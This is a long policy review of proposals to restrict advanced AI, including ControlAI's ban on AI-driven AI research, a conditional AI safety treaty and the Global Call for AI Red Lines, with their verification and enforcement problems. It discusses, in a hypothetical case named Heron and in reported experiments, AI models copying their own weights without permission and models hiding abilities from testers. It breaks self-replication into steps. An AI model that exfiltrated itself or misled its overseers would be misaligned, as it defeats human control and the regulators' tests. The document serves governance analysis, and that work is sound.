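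I think the best reason for the ban follows from the compute cap. At the pace Bengio and colleagues estimate, the same computation achieves about 16 times as much after three years. If using AI for research doubled that pace, so that each year brought two years' progress, the figure would be about 240. A yearly conference might keep up with the first rate but would struggle with the second. Limiting AI's role in research keeps the compute thresholds meaningful for longer. It also gives an earlier warning than a ban on superintelligence, since a regulator can see that a company is handing research to AI well before anyone can show that the result is superintelligent.

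Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the moratorium would leave most AI development alone, and that at current rates AI would automate the vast majority of labor during those 20 years. Models able to do that would include excellent programmers, and the skills that make them useful to a bank are much the same as those an AI company needs for research. Developers would be strongly tempted to use these widely available models to improve AI, and for two decades only the law and its inspectors would stop them.

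### Detecting a breach

AI-assisted research leaves fewer physical traces than a large training run, which inspectors can find by its chips, buildings and electricity use. A model inventing a better training algorithm may run on the same chips as one answering customers' questions, and look the same from outside. Another reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because regulating and monitoring large data centers does not easily block algorithmic progress.

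The plan's cloud rules would help a little. A regulator could use identity checks to learn which customers were AI developers, and its inspectors could then ask what those customers used their models for. The companies themselves hold better evidence. Developers record each change to their code, and a firm that can publish the share of its code that AI writes can show an inspector the records behind that figure. Inspectors could also check logs of requests to a model to see whether staff had asked it to design experiments. Whistleblowers could report a firm that kept a false set of records alongside the real one.

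These measures work best against organized automation at a company that mostly cooperates. An engineer who retypes a model's suggestion, or consults a freely downloadable model on a private computer, leaves no mark in the code. A regulator might tolerate such violations, because a few people retyping suggestions can't produce the fast feedback loop that worries ControlAI. A government that secretly wanted its companies to break the rule would be a harder problem, because other countries would need access to those companies' most valuable secrets to prove it.

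One reader of A Narrow Path worried that a cloud firm or developer would hesitate to use a kill switch if shutting down a system would cost it money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly, but later concluded that the plan's built-in chip controls were meant to do something like this, with company-run shutdowns as a stopgap.

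### A ban on what laboratories now do every day

When ControlAI published the plan, the ban was aimed mostly at future practices. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code, so the same rule would outlaw the way they normally work. A government that adopted it in late 2026 would have to choose between a sudden halt, with companies going back to writing code by hand, and a transition period in which the practice the ban was meant to prevent continued. It would also have to decide what to do about existing models that AI had helped to build, which the short form of the ban doesn't address.

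Companies are moving further away from the ban ControlAI proposes. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AIs to do most of the work of developing better AIs within a short time, with people eventually left to read the results. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a restraint far milder than a ban. He pledged to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving its successors (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

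The process that ControlAI wanted to forbid is now well under way, which makes the ban more relevant than it was in 2024. But the critic who thought it too unpopular to adopt also has a stronger case, because every leading company now depends on something the ban would take away.

### How such a treaty might fail in China

Other readers questioned the evidence in *A Narrow Path*. One checked the introduction and judged about half its claims accurate as written. This reader pointed out that the paper supports a claim about AI rivaling humans by citing an article about someone giving ChatGPT an IQ test, though the reader thought the claim itself was likely true.

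More substantial criticism came from a 2025 policy sprint in which Apart Research, an AI safety group, invited people to find the plan's weaknesses. One entry, listed on Longterm Wiki, was a general critique of the framework. Another described problems that Phase 0 would face at each level of government in China.

The entry first questioned whether a Chinese AI regulator could be independent, because Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party. It cited the blocked 2020 share sale of the financial company Ant Group, in which the securities regulator acted after public criticism from Ant's founder, Jack Ma, alarmed the central authorities. An AI regulator under similar pressure might overlook an underreported training run, then a rigged test. Local officials add to the problem because their careers depend on growth, and an AI company can bring a region money and prestige.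 During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

The author also imagined a company evading the compute thresholds by training several models, each below the limit, and merging them into a much more capable one. This seems the weakest of the scenarios, since a treaty could count the total computation used for all the models. Finally, the national leadership could defect. China will have less reason to comply once it can make enough chips of its own to stop needing foreign ones. *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by states in Phase 1, which the author thought was too late, because a country decides whether to join and whether to cheat during Phase 0.

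The author didn't consider a treaty with China hopeless, and suspected that the United States and its AI companies might currently be the bigger obstacle. China's civil nuclear industry offered a more encouraging precedent. Its regulators are not independent, but international inspectors work alongside them, and this has mostly worked. The author recommended asking for competence and openness instead of independence, presenting extra monitoring as technical support, and offering rewards from the start, such as advanced chips, a role in GUARD and access to the best safety-tested models.

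That advice would improve the plan, but it suits some Phase 0 rules better than others. Nuclear inspectors count material and check sites, and AI inspectors could do much the same with chips. Inspectors checking compliance with the ban on AI improving AI would have to read a company's code and logs, and they would need help from a regulator that may not want them to find violations.

### Lawmakers' support and the 2026 campaign

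ControlAI has put most of its effort since 2024 into persuading legislators. According to its *The Direct Institutional Plan*, countries should first pass the measures at home, then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. The group has drafted an AI bill for Britain and encourages supporters elsewhere to approach their own representatives. Its *How to Help* asks for laws against "precursor technologies" as well as superintelligence. It suggests AI safety institutes, which have only an advisory role, as natural candidates to become the regulator.

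In June 2026 Miotti said there were more than 150 supportive lawmakers in Britain and Canada. By August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reported more than 125 in Britain and more than 30 in Canada, and said the group had briefed over 400 lawmakers in those two countries, the United States and Germany. These are ControlAI's own counts. The British supporters make up a bit under a tenth of the members of the two Houses of Parliament, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and Sir John Whittingdale.

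The lawmakers have also agreed to less than the plan contains. Miotti says they warned about extinction and called for binding limits, "up to a ban" on developing superintelligence. A lawmaker can support that without accepting a 20-year moratorium, let alone a rule against AI-written training code. No government has adopted *A Narrow Path*, though *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that bills in Britain and the United States sought to ban superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that AI already in use has the traits Senator Sanders's bill would prohibit.

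Miotti's 2026 articles are simpler than the plan. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion on 24 June, Miotti (2026) asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban with a "trust but verify" regime. Members would enforce the ban in their own territory and could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence. In the article, Miotti criticizes companies for "cutting humans out" of AI development but doesn't propose a separate ban on AI that improves AI.

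Miotti argues that enforcement is feasible because advanced AI needs a large and conspicuous industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a huge data center in the United Arab Emirates. The argument is persuasive for training runs, at least for now, but less so for the research that makes those runs more efficient. Miotti concedes that better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence cheap enough within a few years that monitoring would fail.

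Miotti (2026) concludes that governments must act before then. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on 23 September, urges them to do so "instead of waiting for another warning shot". On this view, a treaty triggered only by a test or an accident would be inactive during the years when inspectors could still detect what they were looking for.

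## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of the Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory would accept that wait. Its treaty lets companies keep building more capable AI until government testers judge the danger too great. But the later of its two versions meets part of Miotti's objection by having inspectors work from the first day.

The Observatory is a Dutch nonprofit that has worked since 2021 to bring the risk of human extinction into public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, published the first version of the treaty proposal in TIME on 15 November 2024 as *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* and posted it online as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and designed a more detailed version.

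| | TIME article, 2024 | Paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When oversight starts | Not specified | When a model passes a compute threshold |
| What triggers a stop | AI comes too close to escaping human control | Institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | AI safety institutes | A network of AI safety institutes |
| What stops | All potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries | Development of that model |
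| What allows work to go on | The developer shows a regulator that the risk is very low | Not specified |

The 2025 design therefore has two conditions. The compute threshold is a standing rule, and the duty to pause takes effect only after a finding of unacceptable risk.

### How a model comes under oversight

Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. They would have the institutes set and revise it, decide how to count the operations, and add other measures if they wished. They regard compute as a necessary but imperfect first filter, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler.

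The proposal leaves the compute threshold open, which postpones a large decision, since the thresholds suggested elsewhere differ by a factor of ten thousand. Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold was 10²¹ FLOP, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge used 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴, and PauseAI proposed 10²⁵. At 10²¹, a university group with eight A100 chips could need an audit after five days of training, while at 10²⁵ the institutes would deal mostly with large companies.

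The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They could examine a model's answers and either some ("grey-box" access) or all ("white-box" access) of its inner workings. The institutes might also require a safety case.

The developer would need two further audits. These require less sensitive information, so accredited private firms could carry them out. A security audit would check whether an intruder could steal the model's weights or code. A governance audit would cover the company's risk management procedures and its *safety culture*, a nuclear industry term for how seriously an organization and its staff take safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees.

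Cloud firms would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used. Governments would track AI chips through sales reports, customs data and financial records, and inspectors could visit data centers. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Unlike Miotti and Wasil, Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international laboratory, so every organization building a powerful model would face the audits.

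Several of these measures don't need a treaty. The paper recommends that governments introduce customer checks. According to the paper, governments should also be able to introduce security and governance audits fairly easily, since other dangerous industries already have them.

### What the earlier proposals agreed on

Most of the proposals in the review regulate models above a training compute threshold and provide for revising it. Heim and Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. The proposals differ more about what should happen at higher levels of compute or risk. Some reserve the most powerful models for a single international laboratory, and a few also set a ceiling above which nobody may build models. Bilge put that ceiling at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would ban models that pose "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist.

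Researchers and advocates also disagree on whether to write a treaty at all. PauseAI, Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil want a treaty that creates an international agency. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a *framework convention*, in which states first accept broad aims and negotiate detailed obligations later, as they did on climate change. Other researchers expect rivalry and slow ratification to prevent any such agreement in the near future, and would rather strengthen existing organizations and voluntary standards.

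Scholefield and colleagues choose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders, but this doesn't resolve the doubt about whether states would ratify one. They concede that governments and the public may first have to change how they see the risk, and that people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want to require companies to report harmful AI incidents.

The review found wide support for verifying compliance by monitoring chips and data centers. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into the chips. Those devices need more research, and governments might have to refit or retire chips already in use. However, enforcing a pause depends on knowing what chips are doing, and the most feasible methods are better at locating them.

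Proposals also differ in the incentives they offer states to join, which include joint research, a share of AI's benefits and favorable trade. Trager and colleagues would have members restrict trade in AI products with states that failed to meet international standards. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives, and cite research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. However, their own list of provisions includes no trade measures, shared benefits or penalty for a state that ignores a pause.

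### What counts as an unacceptable risk

The TIME article addressed only loss of control. The paper's second condition also covers other malfunctions and malicious use, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This gives the institutes more reasons to stop a model, but they must also judge quite different dangers by one word that the paper does not define.

The proposal also words its test in two ways. In one, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the other, states must pause the model if the institutes "determine" that it does. If the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic's was on biological risk, the model fails the first version and passes the second. Miotti and Wasil had argued for the first version, which puts the burden of proof on developers.

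The first test, if read strictly, could stop every model above the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Under their proposal, that institute and its counterparts would decide whether a model is safe enough.

Barten's TIME article came closer to a definition by proposing that general-purpose AI could continue if its developer showed that the risk of losing control of the model was below, "say, 0.002% per year", which he described as the limit accepted for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper mentions a different nuclear figure, the US regulator's goal of keeping a reactor's yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). This is five times Barten's figure, and core damage may not hurt anyone.

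A limit for each model also allows the total risk to grow with the number of models. If fifty models each carried the 0.002% risk that Barten suggests as a limit, independently of one another, the combined risk would be about 0.1% a year, or roughly 9.5% over a century. That is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI's existential risk is about one in ten over the next hundred years. In Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), a transcript of the London Futurists podcast, Barten gives Ord's estimate as one reason he ranks AI above climate change.

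The larger problem is that nobody has enough data to measure the risk of AI systems escaping control, whereas engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The figure was only an illustration, and the institutes would probably have to rely on judgment for years before they could apply anything like it.

### One model, from registration to pause

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company in California plans to train a model, Heron, with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 A100 chips. At full speed, the chips would pass the threshold in under four days and finish training in about sixteen weeks. The company therefore registers Heron before training starts, and its cloud provider reports the chips.

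A private auditor finds that too many engineers can copy Heron's weights, so the company restricts access. Another auditor interviews the staff and is satisfied with the company's safety culture. Training begins, and the US institute tests the model every four weeks.

In the eighth week, the testers give Heron routine maintenance work in a simulated data center. In 6 of 200 trials, it copies its weights to a machine it has no permission to use. The company submits a safety case in which it argues that its monitoring software caught five of the six attempts and that a real network would have blocked the other.

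To compare this result with a limit of 0.002% a year, the institutes would need to know how often Heron would have such an opportunity in real use, how often the monitoring would fail, and whether an escaped copy could survive and cause a disaster. They can learn something about the monitoring from the test, but very little about the other two.

Suppose six of the network's ten members want a pause, three want more tests and the US institute considers the risk acceptable. A majority rule would stop Heron, while a unanimity rule would let it continue. The paper proposes neither rule, but it notes that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the others would probably have to recognize its results. Under majority rule, six institutes would then overrule the only one that had examined the model fully. But if the treaty let the home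 institute decide, each leading country would judge its own companies.

Even if the majority wins, the institutes can't stop the company themselves. The paper's abstract gives them "authority to pause development", but the treaty provisions make states responsible for carrying out the pause. The US government would therefore have to halt one of its own companies against its own experts' advice.

The order would cover Heron's development. It isn't clear whether the company could still sell the half-trained model or use it for research. Work on a competitor's similar model could continue until its own audit, although Alaga and Schuett's scheme would pause it too, and the TIME version might. The provisions set no time limit on the pause and no test for ending it. Presumably the company would change Heron and ask the institutes to audit it again.

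The institutes would also have to act quickly. If they took eight weeks to decide, the company would have finished training Heron before the order arrived.

### What readers and interviewers said

Barten told the London Futurists podcast that people who work on existential risk strongly supported the idea of an AI safety treaty, although campaigners for an immediate pause were less keen on making it conditional. He said he supported PauseAI's work but would himself find it hard to stop AI immediately if he had the power, because AI had probably not reached a dangerous level and there were strong economic reasons to continue.

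He also argued that people who doubt AI will become that capable have no rational reason to reject the treaty. This argument works better for the TIME version than for the 2025 design, under which audits and customer checks would begin immediately. A government that considered the danger imaginary would have to pay for them and risk a false alarm stopping a valuable model.

One of the hosts asked whether governments would sign anything before an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Barten wasn't sure, but thought that opinion would shift if AI gradually became visibly more capable and dangerous. But a conditional treaty is supposed to be in place before the danger is obvious. If governments sign only once they can see the danger, they may sign at about the time AI reaches the treaty's trigger.

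The hosts also said that nuclear weapons had continued to spread despite treaties, and that AI would be cheaper to build and harder to detect. Barten replied that the world had avoided nuclear war for decades and, like Miotti, said AI could be regulated through its concentrated supply chain. He doubted that regulation would still be possible if one person could build dangerous AI on a home computer.

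A reader of Barten's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025) praised the paper but doubted that the United States and China would give up an advantage. The reader compared the problem to getting large polluters to accept carbon limits, and suggested that the EU, the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN could influence the two countries by acting together. They might have that influence, but an agreement among only those blocs would leave out the United States and China, which Scholefield and colleagues consider essential.

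Another reader asked about Barten's claim that making AI follow human intentions would not be enough to prevent a disaster. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten answered that in a world with many powerful systems, somebody would eventually build an unsafe one, by mistake or on purpose. Safe systems would then have to be able to defend people against it. A treaty that kept anyone from building unsafe AI would remove the need for this defense, but it would have to work everywhere for as long as the danger lasted.

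### The institutes after 2025

The TIME article argued that the institutes could be trusted because they knew how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, were independent of the companies. Six days after it appeared, ten of the institutes launched a network. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations", a role that does not in itself give them power over a company.

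The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* linked to a sharper focus on national security. The institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, although FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the newer abbreviation CAISSI.

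The network dropped "safety" from its name too. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

The network's work since then would help with part of the treaty. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers how to get a model's best performance and how to make results comparable, for example by reporting the settings used to run the model. Institutes would need common methods like these before they could rely on one another's tests. The treaty leaves open which results would change the next decision, something France's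 institute separately advised evaluators to establish.

U.S. policy changes are a more serious obstacle. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages companies to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). This access is voluntary and could begin after training ends. In Heron's case, it might come eight weeks too late to act on the test result.

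Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that by November the center had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House. An institute can withhold results from the public and still share them with its partners, but other countries would have good reason to ask who approved its conclusions.

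The TIME article's argument about independence is incomplete because a public body can be independent of AI companies but not of a government that wants those companies to win. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office credited the center with a leading role in publicizing how Chinese models compare with American ones. Beijing would probably not accept the center as a neutral judge of a Chinese model.

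A treaty could give the institutes new powers and protect them from political pressure. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the American center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But China still isn't a member of the network. The TIME article listed it among the countries with an AI safety institute, while the 2025 paper says it has no official national one and names five Chinese organizations that share similar work. Barten regards the choice between a network and a central international organization as a detail, but that choice would decide whether China had any say in when AI development must stop.

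## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

Several Chinese institutions support the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal that three research and advocacy groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, signed it. The signatories want governments to prohibit some uses and behaviors of AI whether or not a testing body has found a dangerous model.

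The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organized the Call. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organizers counted more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organizations. They now list over 300 people and 90 organizations.

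The signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work at the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Neither the companies nor any government signed.

The four-paragraph Call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It doesn't specify the red lines. The organizers say they don't endorse any particular ones and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Leaving the red lines open probably helped gather signatures, since a child safety campaigner and someone worried about superintelligence could both sign. The deadline gave governments about fifteen months to negotiate what the red lines should be.

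### The organizers' examples

The organizers do offer examples, which they divide into *uses* of AI by people and *behaviors* of AI systems. Their examples of uses to prohibit include:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- letting an AI system pass as human without disclosing what it is
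- manipulating large populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of AI behaviors to prohibit, including helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, attacking critical infrastructure and self-replicating. It also proposes prohibiting any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

A few of these red lines already have some support from states. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, though neither is a binding treaty.

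Some red lines can be written either as rules about how people use AI or as rules about how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives two versions of a ban on impersonation. The first forbids people to direct an AI system to impersonate someone. The second requires developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when a user tries to trick them into it. This version is much harder to satisfy, because developers have to anticipate what millions of users might try.

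### Earlier red lines from Beijing

The self-replication example comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023. At the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes that no AI system should:

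- be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

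The other rules depend on the rule against deception, because a regulator can enforce the first four only by testing systems, and a model that hides its abilities would pass the tests.

The scientists also proposed conditional rules to support the prohibitions. Governments would register models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a common standard. According to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on it, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account records no commitment by the officials.

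Later meetings focused on enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they also suggested an international body that could eventually set verification standards. Meaghan Tobin wrote in the New York Times that national authorities would agree on "warning signs" as well as red lines. Unlike red lines, warning signs can prompt action before anyone has broken a rule.

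In Shanghai in July 2025, two months before the Global Call, the scientists asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and stated that some AI systems already showed an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the participants' warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking capabilities.

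### How a red line differs from a trigger

Many red lines on how AI is used can work without a trigger. A government that promises never to let AI launch nuclear weapons can keep the promise by leaving that decision to people, however capable AI becomes. Other governments may struggle to verify this, because a person who approves whatever the AI recommends looks much like one who is really deciding.

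Rules about a model's behavior also require testing in advance. If a model spreads copies of itself across the internet, punishing its developer won't bring the copies back, so the developer has to find out beforehand whether the model could do it. Somebody also has to decide which test result is close enough to the prohibited behavior to require action.

A ban on self-replication, for example, could be broad or narrow. In a Fudan University experiment that BGR described, a Meta model produced working copies of itself in five of ten trials, and an Alibaba model did so in nine of ten. A ban on copying under those laboratory conditions would already cover models that anyone can download. A narrower rule might cover only a model that could spread without help and against its operators' wishes.

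Suppose spreading in this way takes four steps. The model must copy its weights, break into another machine, obtain enough computing power and keep the copy running. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one half the time completes all four in about 6% of attempts, and raising its success rate at each step to 80% increases that to about 41%. A regulator who tested only the complete sequence might see few successes until the danger was close.

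It would be better to test each step separately and act when a model could reliably do, say, three of the four. The developer might then have to cut off the model's internet access and pause training until inspectors had checked the safeguards. The ban on self-replication would apply throughout, but a test result would trigger the duty to pause. A treaty would have to settle who announces that result and what lets training resume.

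A red line is stricter than the Conditional AI Safety Treaty once a model has the forbidden ability. The imaginary model Heron made 6 unauthorized copies of itself in 200 trials. Under the treaty, institutes could weigh that result against the company's monitoring software. The Global Call's example red line would prohibit developing a system that can replicate itself without authorization, so Heron would be unlawful even with good monitoring.

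### Where self-improvement becomes a violation

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that self-replication is easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. An AI system that asks for a faster computer might be seeking power or just trying to finish its work. But the article treats copying and self-improvement as one behavior, and only copying has a clear result. Copying either produces a second working model or it doesn't, whereas improvement comes in small amounts and from many sources.

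Experts discussed this problem in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference held that year in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants noted that AI was already helping to train and improve other AI, so any limit would look arbitrary and provoke technical and political disputes. One option they discussed was banning systems that update their own weights as they run.

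In September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society suggested another approach with AI Safety Connect, which organizes AI safety meetings for governments, companies and researchers. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, the three organizations ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until developers can do it safely, using a common threshold that independent experts would verify.

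| Version | What it would restrict | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself, or to create systems at least as capable | Copying or improvement with human approval and assistance |
| Global Call's example | AI able to replicate or significantly improve itself | Replication or improvement with explicit human authorization |
| Idea from the Athens Roundtable, 2025 | AI that updates its own weights while running | Other AI-assisted research |
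| AI Safety Connect statement, 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, with a threshold still to be set | Self-improvement once developers can do it safely |

If a company's managers authorized a model to design and train its successor, then left it to work alone for a month, they would violate the Beijing rule, which requires human assistance as well as approval. They could argue that this was lawful under the Global Call's version because they had authorized it. It would be lawful under the Athens idea if the old model's own weights stayed fixed. Under the 2026 statement, its legality would depend on a threshold that nobody has set.

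The statement is also a change of approach by two of the Call's three organizers. Unlike a red line, which has no condition for lifting it, the limit in the statement would last only until self-improvement is safe. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence also has a condition for relaxing it. A conditional limit seems more realistic now that AI does much of the work of AI research, but somebody will have to decide what counts as safe, and the statement includes no test for that.

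### Verification and enforcement

The organizers' examples of existing red lines include if-then commitments. They cite OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company would halt further development of a model with critical cyberattack capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The organizers want AI companies' differing definitions of critical capabilities to become stricter and more consistent.

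The organizers envisage enforcement through a binding treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. Other experts could help with the definitions. The organizers point out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported in March 2026 on ways that people might misuse AI in its field.

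Many of the Athens participants warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification, and there was strong support for requiring independent tests before a model's release. Participants also supported *cryptographic commitments*, in which a developer publishes a coded fingerprint of a record, such as a log of a training run. The fingerprint can reveal later tampering, because a changed record no longer matches it, but it cannot show that the original record was accurate or complete.

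Another proposal would have governments set the safety requirements and license private organizations to check whether models met them. A developer whose model failed could lose its license to operate. Participants also wanted companies and governments to report AI incidents, because a near miss might show that a system was approaching a red line. They discussed capability thresholds that would automatically trigger tighter restrictions and signal when to slow or stop development, but did not define the thresholds.

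They were much less hopeful about a treaty. They broadly agreed that governments would probably avoid binding international limits in the near term, and that working through existing laws, public procurement and coalitions of countries was more practical. The Call had asked for an enforceable global agreement less than three months earlier.

The organizers are more optimistic about historical precedent and cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that a determined coalition can produce binding rules without the largest military powers. That treaty is a better precedent for some red lines than for others. A country that gives up landmines stops endangering people with its own mines even if other countries keep theirs, but one that bans self-improving AI at home remains exposed to systems built elsewhere. The Athens participants considered coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite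 for any universal red line on loss of control.

### Support, doubts and criticism

Early press coverage emphasized the prominent signatories and the most familiar examples. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) mentioned nuclear launches and mass surveillance in its opening paragraph. Signatories mostly emphasized AI's dangers. Russell, who founded the Berkeley center, called highly capable AI potentially the most significant event in human history and urged world powers to make sure it was not the last. The lawyer Marc Rotenberg's argument, written for a talk listed in IEEE's *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines*, was more practical. He argued that well-defined red lines give developers clarity and leave room for useful innovation.

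A common objection is that red lines would stop innovation. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* reports that one of the organizers raised this objection with the physicist Anthony Aguirre during the launch week. Aguirre replied that unregulated development was not the same as progress, and pointed to nuclear diplomacy as evidence that countries could cooperate. How much innovation a red line would stop depends on its wording, which the Call leaves open. A ban on AI nuclear launches would hardly affect AI companies, but a strict ban on AI able to improve itself could stop their most valuable research.

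Dong, a commentator at Tsinghua University, supports checks on AI that don't depend on trust, but argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that some questions will remain political, including where to draw red lines. For example, inspectors might agree that a model can find software flaws while their governments disagree about whether to prohibit that ability, which also helps people fix the flaws.

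Supporters also disagree about priorities. In July 2026 the rights group Global Partners Digital (2026) described wide agreement on red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. The organizers report a different convergence from their workshops, on six areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
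- mass manipulation
- children's safety

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that mass surveillance, one of the campaign's examples, is missing from these six areas. It also found that the rules in these countries fit poorly with the international debate, which is mostly about proving, before a model goes on sale, that it lacks a dangerous capability. Middle powers that wanted to lead on red lines might therefore need new kinds of domestic law.

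The organizers say the six areas emerged independently at every workshop. This is fairly weak evidence of an international consensus, because the workshops were part of the same campaign and at least some had invited audiences. The Athens participants added human rights and the control of critical infrastructure. People who agree that loss of control is unacceptable may still disagree about which systems to ban.

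### The campaign in 2026 and its deadline

The campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months, including one beside India's AI summit in February 2026 and another at a conference at UNESCO's Paris headquarters. The organizers say they engaged with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, took up the Call at an event about parliaments' role in setting limits on AI. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

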